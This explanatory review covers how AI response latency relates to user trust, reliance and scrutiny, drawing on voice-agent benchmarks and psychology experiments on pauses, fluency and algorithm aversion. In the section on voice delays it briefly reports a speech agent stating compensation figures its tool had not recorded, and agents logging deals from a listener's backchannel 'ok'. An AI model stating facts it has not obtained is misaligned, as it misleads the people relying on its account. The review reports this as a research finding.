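# Does response speed change how much people trust and scrutinize AI outputs?

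## What do speed, trust and scrutiny mean when someone asks an AI a question?

AI assistants answer questions in text or speech. Most run on large language models, programs that produce an answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Some answers start within a second, while others take minutes because the model first generates a long stretch of intermediate reasoning. All of these systems sometimes give wrong answers, so users have to decide what to believe, what to act on and what to check. Since the 1960s, researchers in human-computer interaction have studied how waiting affects people at computers. Newer questions are whether the speed of an AI's answer changes how much people trust it and how carefully they examine it, and whether designers should ever slow a system down on purpose.

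A "fast" AI response can refer to at least three different times, and people often say "trust" when they mean something they could observe directly, such as whether someone clicked "accept".

### Three times

Response latency is the time from the end of a person's request to the start of the system's answer. Delivery rate is how fast the answer arrives once it has started, in words or tokens per second. Decision time is how long the person takes, or has, to judge the answer before acting on it.

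An experimenter can change the delay before an answer starts without changing how fast the text then appears. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, built a chatbot whose first text appeared 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each request, with the rest following at 25 tokens per second in every condition. A 300-token answer therefore takes 12 seconds to appear in all three conditions, and finishes 14 seconds after the request in the fastest and 32 seconds after it in the slowest. The reader can then study it for as long as they like.

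Under a deadline, a slower answer leaves less time to decide. Someone with one minute for the whole exchange has 46 seconds left after the fast answer is complete and 28 seconds after the slow one. A study that adds delay under a fixed deadline therefore also cuts decision time.

A reasoning model may show some of its intermediate reasoning early, while the answer is still a minute away. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, therefore reports a "time to first answer token", which includes the time the model spends reasoning before it answers.

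### Where a voice system's delay comes from

In a text chat, the model accounts for most of the latency. Speech adds steps before and after the model. In a common design called a cascade, the system first has to detect that the caller has finished speaking and transcribe the caller's words. The language model then produces the beginning of a reply, a synthesizer turns that into sound, and the sound travels to the caller's device and starts to play.

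Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe phone agents that the company Hippocratic AI runs for patients, and they treat the wait as a budget:

> time to first audio = end-of-speech detection + transcription + model's first output + speech synthesis + playback

They estimate 150 to 300 milliseconds for detection and transcription combined, aim for about 500 from the model, and allow 100 to 200 for synthesis. Using the middle of each range and assuming another 100 milliseconds for playback, the total is 225 + 500 + 150 + 100 = 975 milliseconds, just under their one-second target. At the top of each range, these steps take the full second before playback begins.

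Real waits can be much longer. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines to three agents that negotiate freight rates and timed the replies at the listener's end. Two agents were cascades, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in audio and produces speech at the same time. The median waits were 2.6, 3.1 and 2.4 seconds, respectively.

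Part of the excess came from detecting when the speaker had finished. A silence may be the end of a sentence or just a hesitation, and LiveKit's detector, which usually needed 578 milliseconds, waited the maximum 2.5 seconds in 31% of responses. Tool calls, in which the model uses an outside program (here, for example, to check a price), added roughly another second in every system. Transcription added almost nothing to the wait because it ran at the same time as the end-of-turn detection, so summing the stages can overstate the total.

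Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that such a detector cuts the speaker off if it decides too soon and makes the system feel sluggish if it decides too late. To avoid this, OpenAI removed the detector from the audio path. GPT-Live can also keep talking while a second, slower model works on the hard part. Braun (2026), in *Voice-Light*, kept the cascade but had it start preparing a reply after a fraction of a second of silence and discard the draft if the speaker went on. Over 36 turns in Braun's own test sessions, the median time from the detected end of speech to the first audio from the server was 758 milliseconds.

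A voice system can start speaking before it has an answer. GPT-Live's first sound reached the listener after a median of 2.1 seconds and its content after 2.4, because it sometimes opened with a filler such as "let me check". When a response depended on looking up a price or a form of compensation, GPT-Live had usually begun to speak before the result came back. Popoca Moran and colleagues also found that in 61 of its 77 calls it stated at least one compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the cascades. These counts, which they did not test statistically, suggest that some of GPT-Live's speed came from speaking before it had the facts.

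### How long people wait in late 2026

Published latencies depend heavily on when timing starts and stops. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) defines turn-taking latency as how quickly the agent starts its reply after the user finishes. OpenAI reports 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, a third of the listener's wait in the freight calls. Most of the difference came from the network and OpenAI's own service, which together added about 1.4 seconds, nearly the same amount in every response.

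The table gives some current values, subject to that warning. The voice-model figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* and the text figures from its *LLM Leaderboard*. The phone-app figures are older. They come from *TASTE2* (2026), a technical report on an experimental speech model whose developers timed competing apps in March 2026, with five trials per app.

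| System | Wait before the answer starts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.8 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.2 s | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-Live-1 | 1.2–1.3 s | Artificial Analysis |
| ChatGPT Voice app, March 2026 | 1.4 s | *TASTE2* |
| Grok voice app, March 2026 | 2.3 s | *TASTE2* |
| Gemini Live app, March 2026 | 4.0 s | *TASTE2* |
| Three freight-negotiation agents | 2.4–3.1 s | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
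| GPT-5.5 Instant (text) | 2.0 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen4 Max (text, with reasoning) | 103 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (text, with reasoning) | 145 s | Artificial Analysis |

GPT-5.5 Instant is a fair stand-in for ordinary chat because OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced it in May as ChatGPT's default model. Voice and ordinary chat thus both start within a few seconds. Models that reason at length take much longer. The ten top-scoring entries on the text leaderboard took between 36 and 337 seconds to begin their answers, and half took more than two and a half minutes. The delay depends largely on how much reasoning the user or developer asks for. At its low-effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 begins its answer after 2.3 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis.

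### Older yardsticks for waiting

Software designers have long used three limits for response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within about 1 second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and after about 10 seconds the user's attention drifts. Tan and colleagues trace these limits to early research on human-computer interaction, including a 1968 analysis by Robert Miller, who treated work at a computer as a kind of conversation and estimated that a pause of around four seconds interrupts it. Later usability guidance settled on the round numbers. The limits are approximate and shift with users' expectations, so people used to near-instant web search notice a delay of little more than a second.

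People reply to each other much faster in conversation. Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in 2009 and found that the most common gap between turns was between 0 and 200 milliseconds. That is too little time to compose a reply, so listeners must start planning one while the other person is still talking. A voice assistant that starts after one second takes at least five times as long as the usual human gap, and the freight agents took at least twelve times as long. A two-minute wait for a reasoning model is twelve times the ten-second limit, and the user may well have moved on to another task by then.

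These benchmarks concern comfort, flow and attention, not how well a person judges an answer. A long wait might irritate people without changing how well they check the answer, and a pleasantly quick exchange might make them check it less well. Finding out requires measuring belief and behavior, and the common measures capture quite different things.

### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system's output. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the system, for instance on a seven-point scale from "not at all reliable" to "completely reliable". These ratings are easy to collect, but what people say about a system can differ from what they do with it. Ratings of related qualities, such as the thoughtfulness and usefulness ratings that Tan and colleagues collected, are even weaker evidence about trust.

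Reliance means acting on the output, whether or not the person trusts it. An employee five minutes from a deadline may paste in a paragraph from the AI even though she doubts it. Researchers usually measure reliance by acceptance, meaning whether the person adopts a recommendation, copies the text, or changes an earlier answer to match the AI's.

A log can record an acceptance that nobody gave. In a separate set of the freight calls, the test program played an "ok" while the agent was still speaking, as people do to show that they are listening. The agent then registered a deal in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls. In one of these calls, the log contained the agent's full question, asking whether the two sides agreed on the price, followed by "Ok," which would count as an acceptance. Only the beginning of the agent's message had played.

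Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Researchers have to know which answers are right to measure either one, so they often plant errors in their experiments. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject.

Scrutiny is any effort to judge whether an output is right, from rereading a sentence to disputing it in a follow-up question. Verification is the part of scrutiny that involves consulting evidence beyond the answer, such as opening a cited source, running the code, or looking up the dose on the package. Researchers track scrutiny through reading time and follow-up questions, and verification through clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. These measures are imperfect because they track effort, which doesn't always match success.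 A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose at a glance without clicking anything, while another reader may open the source and skim past the line that contradicts the answer. Error detection is therefore the most informative measure. It covers how many planted errors people catch and how many correct answers they flag by mistake.

### A hundred answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. User A accepts all of them. User B accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. User C also accepts 80 answers but picks them at random, so on average 64 are right and 16 are wrong.

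| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 10% |
| C | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% |

B and C have the same acceptance rate and might well give the same trust rating, but only B can tell good answers from bad. B accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. For A and C the difference is zero. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgments under uncertainty, separates a person's ability to discriminate from their general readiness to say yes. C is less ready to say yes than A but no better at discriminating, so the answers C uses are right 80% of the time, the same as A's.

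If a company adds a delay or a warning to its assistant and acceptance falls from 100% to 80%, the change may have turned its users into Bs or into Cs. The company can't tell which from the acceptance rate or a drop in trust ratings, because people can trust an assistant less without scrutinizing its answers better.

The difference matters a lot in practice. Compared with A, user B avoids 12 errors but loses 8 right answers, which is a net benefit if accepting a wrong answer does more than two thirds as much harm as rejecting a right one. User C avoids 4 errors but loses 16 right answers, which is a net benefit only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In that case, C would do even better to ignore the assistant altogether.

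## What do people infer from how long an answer took?

A user who can't judge an answer on its merits still knows how long it took. Suppose a voice assistant pauses for ten seconds before saying that two medicines are safe to take together. One listener may think it was checking carefully, while another may think it was unsure or that the connection had dropped. If a pharmacist paused that long, a listener might also suspect her of hiding something. All of these explanations are reasonable, but some would raise trust and others would lower it. Much of what psychologists know about how people choose among these explanations comes from experiments with human responders.

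### Reading a person's pause

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. In *The effort heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) gave people a poem and told half of them it had taken 4 hours to write and the other half 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it, as the website Big Think recounts. In another experiment, people compared two paintings by the same artist and gave the higher rating to whichever one they were told had taken longer.

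Only the second of these results has held up well. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. They found the painting effect again, but the poem effect was absent in one sample and mixed in a second, revised attempt. A plausible reason is that few people know how long a poem should take, so they learn little from "18 hours" alone but can easily use "longer than the other one." The inference is also easy to change. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) reminded some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, and what people concluded from the artist's effort depended on which idea they had in mind.

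People can also take slowness as a sign of doubt. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an earlier experiment about two people who each find a wallet full of cash and keep it. Observers judged the one who hesitated less dishonest than the one who kept it at once, apparently because hesitation suggested inner conflict.

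Hesitation looks much worse when the question is simple and the answer is in the speaker's interest. For *Slow Lies*, Ziano and Wang (2020) recorded people answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had stolen money from their employer, and inserted up to ten seconds of silence before otherwise identical answers. About 1,100 listeners rated the speakers' sincerity on a 7-point scale. One second of silence made no detectable difference. Two seconds lowered the rating by 0.4 points and five seconds by 0.8, and ten seconds lowered it no more than five did. In a video version, a suspect denied the theft either immediately or after about five seconds. Viewers judged the quick suspect guilty 40% of the time and the slow one 73%.

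Viewers had some reason to suspect slow answers. The research that Ziano and Wang review suggests that people take longer to answer when they lie, because they have to hold back the truth and invent something else. But an average tendency is weak evidence about one suspect, and people find response speed hard to ignore. In a further experiment with the same kind of video, viewers voted guilty 75% of the time for slow suspects and 31% for fast ones. When the researchers explicitly told viewers to disregard speed, the gap shrank to 60% against 35%.

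The freight-negotiation agents in the previous section took between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds to reply. Going by Ziano and Wang's results, a person who paused that long before a simple denial would already sound less sincere. That is a concern for anyone building a voice assistant, but Ziano and Wang tested only human responders, so their results don't show that people think a slow machine is lying. A caller may well blame the phone line for a machine's silence.

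In ordinary conversation, quick replies make people seem to get along. For *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022) recorded 322 ten-minute conversations, mostly between strangers. People felt more connected when the gaps between turns were shorter, and their partner's speed mattered more than their own. To test whether the gaps themselves were responsible, the researchers took clips from six conversations, cut the gaps to a fifth of their length or doubled them, and played the results to 450 listeners. The same conversation sounded more enjoyable and connected with short gaps than with long ones.

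Even this depends on how well the speakers know each other. In *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (2023), the same research group studied silences longer than two seconds. Strangers felt less connected as these silences began, while friends felt more connected. Feeling connected to someone is different from believing what they say, so these experiments are at most indirect evidence about trust in a spoken answer.

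### Slow people and slow algorithms

In seven studies with 1,928 participants, Efendić and colleagues tested whether people interpret an algorithm's delay the way they interpret a person's. In the first, participants imagined being a university admissions officer predicting how well applicants would do. Each prediction came from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast, and a phrase such as "straight away" or "after a long pause" described how long it had taken. Participants then rated how accurate they thought the prediction was. Later studies changed the setting to product sales, employee absence and football.

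The table shows how slowness changed those ratings, in standardized differences (Cohen's *d*z) between slow and fast predictions. A plus sign means slowness helped. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Study | Participants | Task | Slow human | Slow algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | Students' success | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 302 | Product sales | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 486 | Product sales | +0.85 | −0.14 |
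| 4a | 100 | Students' success | +0.67 | not significant |
| 4b | 100 | Employee absence | +0.43 | not significant |
| 5 | 236 | Football results | not tested | −0.26 |
| 7 | 200 | Football results | not tested | −0.39 |

People thought better of a colleague who took time and worse of an algorithm that did, though the effect for the algorithm was real but small. In Study 3, slowness raised the colleague's rating from 3.34 to 4.85 on a 7-point scale and lowered that of the algorithm, StatCast, from 4.91 to 4.69, so the slow colleague was rated about the same as the algorithm at either speed. The very large effect for the colleague in that study deserves some suspicion because the accuracy question reminded participants that the response was "delayed" or "quick".

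Study 3 also examined why. About 81% of participants who judged humans said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, while about 79% of those who judged algorithms said it was easy for an algorithm. Both groups took slowness as a sign of effort. Participants who thought the colleague had put in more effort tended to rate the colleague's prediction as more accurate, but perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy for StatCast. The result for the colleague also suggests that participants didn't mainly interpret the pause as doubt, since they should then have rated the prediction as less accurate.

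In Study 6, people rated how likely they were to disregard StatCast's prediction and consult a colleague. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a fast one. A separate group of 50 people, who heard nothing about speed, averaged 3.54, almost the same as the fast condition. People seem to take an algorithm's speed for granted and hold slowness against it, rather than giving it credit for being fast.

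The final study paid participants for correct choices instead of asking them to rate imaginary forecasts. Participants saw predictions for 12 upcoming matches in the second tier of English football, each with a response time that was either fast (0.9 to 2.9 seconds) or slow (10.9 to 12.9 seconds). Each person then chose three predictions and earned 5 pence for every one that came true. The researchers had assigned the times at random, so speed was unrelated to accuracy. Yet 381 of the 600 choices (63.5%) were fast predictions, compared with the 50% expected if participants had ignored speed. Fast predictions made up 67.6% of the Americans' choices and 59.3% of the British participants', who knew more about the league. Participants could earn at most 15 pence, so this isn't strong evidence about high-stakes decisions, but it does show that response speed affects which predictions people rely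 on as well as how much they say they trust them.

In all the studies except that last one, participants read a description of the delay instead of waiting through it, so their inferences weren't mixed with irritation at waiting. But the results may understate the effect of a real wait, or overstate it, since a label beside each prediction draws attention to a delay that a busy user might not notice. Some of the descriptions also weren't neutral. "With a substantial lag," for example, implies that the prediction came later than it should have. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the paid study gave the delay in seconds and found the largest effect for algorithms in the table.

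### What happened when the task got harder

If people penalize a slow algorithm because they think its task is easy, the penalty should disappear or reverse for a hard task. Studies 4a and 4b tested this by telling participants either that nine or ten valid pieces of information were available, which made the prediction easy, or that only one or two were, which made it very difficult.

Difficulty did change how people interpreted the delay. When predictions were difficult, participants rated the slow ones as more accurate in Studies 4a and 4b (0.25 and 0.35). When predictions were easy, slowness lowered the ratings in Study 4a (0.24) and made no difference in Study 4b. Efendić and colleagues conclude that once people know how hard the task is, response time has a similar effect on how they judge predictions from humans and algorithms.

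That seems too strong. In both studies, slowness still raised the colleague's ratings much more than StatCast's, and the researchers found no sign that this gap depended on task difficulty. Slowness had no significant effect on StatCast's ratings overall, but with about 50 people judging it in each study, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as those in Studies 1 to 3. The safest reading is that both difficulty and the kind of responder matter.

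### Evidence that slow machines can gain trust

Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, got nearly the opposite result. In their laboratory experiment, 116 students received advice from an AI and had a financial incentive to do well. The researchers varied whether the AI responded quickly or slowly and whether the task called for quick, intuitive thinking or slow, deliberate thinking. In both kinds of task, students showed less algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, when the AI took longer to respond.

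This is one small experiment against seven larger ones, but Efendić and colleagues also found a similar result. In a supplementary study that varied the adviser's expertise, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when the adviser had average expertise, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. So the penalty for slow algorithms doesn't always appear, even in their own studies.

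Research on customer service suggests that people can also value a slower service more if they see work being done while they wait. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton coined the term "labor illusion" for this effect in 2011. In five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, they found that people could prefer a site that made them wait to one that returned the same results instantly, provided that the slower site showed signs of effort. Seeing that effort also made people feel that they owed the site something.

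This finding is narrower than designers might hope. The customers watched a display of work, so the finding gives no reason to expect that people would value a service more after waiting at a blank screen or on a silent phone line. The customers also rated the service's value, which is different from believing that a particular flight is the cheapest or a particular statement is true. Both sites returned identical results, so any extra value customers saw in the slower one did not come from the results themselves. A later section covers whether companies should stage effort this way.

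### Comparing the wait with the expected wait

Most of these results fit the idea that people compare how long an answer took with how long they think that responder should need for that task. An answer that arrives much sooner than expected seems careless, while a much later one suggests trouble. Efendić and colleagues build on earlier work by Kupor and others, who found that people rated decisions as better when more thought had gone into them, but only if the decisions were difficult.

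This explains why a pause helps a colleague who is forecasting sales but hurts a suspect who is denying a theft. Forecasting takes thought, whereas people usually know right away whether they have stolen something. Ziano and Wang tested a version of this idea with a man who denies stealing some candy. When the alleged theft was earlier that day, a ten-second delay lowered his sincerity rating from 4.65 to 3.03. When it was ten years ago, the rating fell only from 4.07 to 3.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. When he was accused of a murder ten years ago, the delay still made him seem less sincere, presumably because people would remember killing someone without having to think about it.

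The account makes different predictions about AI answers to easy and hard questions. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for the capital of Australia. Ordinary chat answers start after about two seconds, so the user will probably expect this one at least that fast. If it takes 20 seconds, about ten times as long as expected, the account predicts that the user will trust the same answer less.

Now suppose the user asks whether a clause in a 30-page lease is enforceable, and expects a careful reply to take about a minute. If the reply comes after two seconds, the user will suspect the system hasn't read the lease. A minute will seem about right, and after ten minutes the user will suspect a crash. Trust should therefore rise with response time until roughly the expected time, then fall. Adding 18 seconds to a two-second reply should reduce trust in the answer about Australia and increase trust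 in the answer about the lease.

None of this depends on whether the answer is correct. If a well-timed delay makes people more willing to accept an assistant's answers about a lease, they will accept more of both its right and wrong answers, unless the delay happens to correlate with accuracy. In the previous section's example of a hundred answers, the delay would make user B behave more like user A. The assistant presumably also makes more mistakes on hard questions, so people would trust it more on the questions where that trust could do the most harm.

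The account explains when a delay will seem odd but not what people will infer from it. In another of Ziano and Wang's experiments, a friend tastes your cake and waits 15 seconds before giving a verdict. The delay lowered the friend's sincerity rating by 1.2 points when the verdict was "It's really good", but by only 0.4 when it was "It's really bad". The question and the wait were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what people think the friend had a motive to hide.

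For algorithms, the account doesn't fit some details of the Efendić studies. If people marked StatCast down for working too hard at an easy task, those who thought it had put in more effort should have given lower accuracy ratings, and they didn't. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign that the software is buggy. That is plausible and would explain why effort seemed not to matter, but they didn't test it. In the difficulty studies, the "difficult" predictions were difficult because there was almost no information to go on, and it isn't obvious why an algorithm should need longer to process two facts than ten. Participants may simply have responded to the word "difficult".

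In Study 5, the gap in quality ratings between fast and slow predictions appeared to widen with experience. Each participant saw 12 football predictions that were either all fast or all slow. The slow group rated the first prediction 0.44 points lower than the fast group did, and the twelfth 0.78 points lower. The gap should have narrowed as people learned that StatCast is always slow and stopped being surprised by it. Perhaps reading a dozen phrases about lags and delays kept participants aware that it was late, in which case real waiting might produce a different pattern.

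Finally, the 116 students were less averse to the slower AI on both kinds of task. The account can explain this if the students expected an AI to need some time for either one. But Efendić and colleagues asked people whether a task was easy or difficult, not how many seconds it should take, and without that number the account can be made to fit almost any result afterward. Expectations have probably also changed since 2020. People who imagined a statistical formula called StatCast had little reason to think that a computer should ever need a minute, while someone who now uses a reasoning model may routinely wait two minutes for an answer.

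## Does ease of processing make a claim seem true, and does more thinking time correct that?

People tend to treat processing fluency, which is how easy information feels to take in or think about, as a sign that a claim is true. If an answer feels easier to process when it immediately follows its question, speed could make it more convincing even to people who never consider what the speed means, such as how hard the responder worked. More time to think might then undo the effect. Psychologists have tested each of these steps, but mostly with trivia, puzzles and news headlines, and hardly ever with AI answers.

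### How ease comes to feel like truth

Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list many things that make information easier to take in, including strong contrast between text and background, readable fonts and handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent. None of these affects whether a claim is true, but people notice the ease more readily than its cause and may attribute it to the claim itself. They then seem to apply a rule of thumb, roughly that a claim that is easy to take in is familiar and therefore probably right.

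Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem more true when they are easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were somewhat harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than chance.

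The effect of color was small (Cohen's *d* = 0.13). Repetition has a larger effect. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues found that people rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones (*d* = 0.49). Most researchers attribute this to fluency too, since a statement is easier to process the second time. But people may also remember something about a repeated claim, and changing a statement's color doesn't add any such memory. The color result is therefore probably the better guide to how much truer a clear layout or a smooth voice could make an AI's answer seem.

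Treating ease as a sign of truth is often sensible. Brashier and Marsh argue in *Judging Truth* that people judge claims using three kinds of information: how often claims in general are true, feelings such as ease, and whatever relevant facts they can remember. Most claims people encounter are true, so a bias toward accepting them usually leads to the right judgment. People have also probably read that Canberra is the capital of Australia more often than they have read that Sydney is, so the familiar version tends to be the right one. Ease becomes a poor guide when its source is unrelated to truth, as when a language model writes a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one.

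Ease also seems to matter mostly when people can compare easier claims with harder ones. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) found that when the same person judged some claims with photos and others without, related photos made claims seem truer and unrelated photos made them seem falser. The photos made no difference when separate groups each saw only one kind of claim. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, review how ease of processing affects what people like as well as what they believe.

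If the same holds for AI, fluency may not make claims seem truer to someone who uses one fluent assistant all day, because they have come to expect it, but it might for someone who switches between a clear assistant and a clumsy one. Experiments that show each participant both a smooth and an awkward version could therefore overstate the effect in ordinary use.

### When a solution follows at once

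The closest laboratory analogue of an instant answer is a 2010 experiment by Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber. Participants saw an anagram or a math problem, followed by a solution. The researchers varied the delay before the solution by fractions of a second. Participants were more inclined to think the solution was true when it appeared sooner. The researchers had chosen the delay, so it was no evidence about whether the solution was right.

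In *Gaining Insight Into the “Aha” Experience*, the same two psychologists propose an explanation for why a sudden insight comes with a feeling of being right. When a solution suddenly appears, a problem that was hard to think about becomes easy. That surprising gain in fluency feels good, makes the solution seem true, and raises people's confidence in their judgment.

The fluency explanation and the expected-time account from the previous section make different predictions about hard questions. On the expected-time account, a two-second reply about a lease should seem careless. If Topolinski and Reber's effect extends to waits of several seconds, the same reply should feel truer than a slower one. Both effects might occur at once and partly cancel out. The two accounts make the same prediction for the question about Australia's capital, so a study that used only easy questions couldn't distinguish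 between them.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect extends that far. Response times for different AI systems differ by seconds or even minutes, far more than the intervals in the experiment. The solution to an anagram is also a single word that people take in at a glance, whereas a chatbot's answer appears over several seconds, and the part that resolves the user's question may come anywhere in it. The user may also not have been puzzling over the question, in which case the answer relieves no difficulty.

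A fast answer can still be hard to process. Response latency is how long the system takes to answer, while fluency is how easy the answer feels to read or listen to. An assistant can reply in under a second with a dense paragraph of tax law, or take two minutes and return one clear sentence. Testing whether speed itself makes AI answers feel true therefore requires changing only the latency and keeping the wording, layout and delivery rate the same. Otherwise a faster model might seem more believable just because it writes shorter sentences.

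Experiments on insight by Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that timing matters. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, participants solved an anagram and then rated the truth of a claim associated with it. The second experiment had 676 participants, some of whom waited ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the full claim, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity*. Without the wait, truth ratings averaged 7.27 when participants had solved the anagram and 6.67 when they hadn't. With the wait, the averages were 6.00 and 6.11.

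The first of those gaps is tiny (*d* = 0.09) and was not statistically significant by itself, although the difference between the two conditions was. The link between a claim's rating and whether the participant had felt an "aha" moment also depended on the delay, with much stronger statistical evidence. So a ten-second delay may be enough to keep a feeling of insight from carrying over to the next thing a person reads. This supports short pauses, but the pause here came between the participant's own insight and an unrelated claim, not between a question and an AI's answer.

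People have some reason to trust their own sudden insights. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* reports four experiments in which solutions that people said came to them suddenly were, on average, more accurate than those they worked out step by step. The researchers suggest that an insight arrives only once unconscious work on the problem is complete, whereas people who run out of time while working step by step may guess. This reasoning doesn't apply to an answer that appears suddenly on a screen, because its suddenness depends on the model and the network, and the user has done none of the work that would make suddenness a sign of accuracy.

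### Hard-to-read print

If people are more likely to believe information that is easy to process, making it harder to read might lead them to think more carefully. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this in 2007 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known problem asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Forty Princeton students took the test, half in a normal font and half in one that was hard to read. The normal-font group averaged 1.90 correct answers out of three, and the hard-to-read group averaged 2.45.

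The result didn't hold up in later experiments, although several bestselling books reported it, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 participants. Participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, which rules out anything like the original gain of 0.55.

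The percentages who solved each problem show what probably went wrong.

| Problem | Original, normal font | Original, hard-to-read font | All 17 studies, normal font | All 17 studies, hard-to-read font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
| Machines making widgets | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Lily pads on a lake | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |

The entire original effect came from the widgets problem, which only 4 of the 20 students in the normal-font group solved. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if half of the normal-font group had also solved it, the original result would have been far from significant (*p* = 0.36). The effect most likely appeared because those 20 students happened to do badly on one question.

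Defenders of the original finding suggested that hard-to-read fonts help only people who are able to benefit from thinking longer. To test this, Meyer and colleagues looked at 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once they learned that the tempting answers were wrong. On their first try, these people averaged 2.46 correct answers in the normal font and 2.45 in the hard-to-read one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later found no benefit at any level of numeracy.

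In the four studies that timed people, the difficult font slowed them from a typical 50 seconds to 53, but they didn't get more answers right. They may have just been reading more slowly, or wondering about the odd font. So if an AI system is slowed down to make users think, and they take longer to respond, that alone doesn't show that they thought more.

Memory is a partial exception. Meyer and colleagues judged in 2015 that, on balance, hard-to-read fonts might help people remember text, presumably because slower reading helps memory even when it doesn't improve reasoning. But even that benefit looks unreliable, because Taylor, Sanson and colleagues found no sign of it with Sans Forgetica, a hard-to-read font, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*.

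### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 1990, following Spinoza, that people believe a claim in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterward, with further effort. They contrasted this with Descartes's view that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert's team is right, anything that interrupts people just after they take in an answer will leave them believing it.

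In the first experiment, participants saw true and false statements and were sometimes interrupted while processing them. Interruption made them more likely to consider false statements true, but no more likely to consider true ones false. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, when participants learned whether a claim was true or false before they took it in. In the third, simply understanding a false statement made people more likely to consider it true later.

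The lopsided errors fit Spinoza's model well, but ordinary forgetting and guessing could also produce them. Suppose interruption makes people forget, 40% of the time, whether a statement was true or false. They then guess "true" nine times out of ten, because most claims are true. They will mistake 36 of every 100 false statements for true ones, but only 4 of every 100 true statements for false ones. They make these errors without initially believing the false statements, by falling back on a reasonable guess, much as Brashier and Marsh's account predicts.

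The third experiment has a rival explanation too. People who have processed a statement once will find it more familiar the next time, and familiar statements seem truer. Whether participants can answer "I don't know" also matters, because when they have to choose between true and false, someone who has suspended judgment looks the same as someone who believes the statement.

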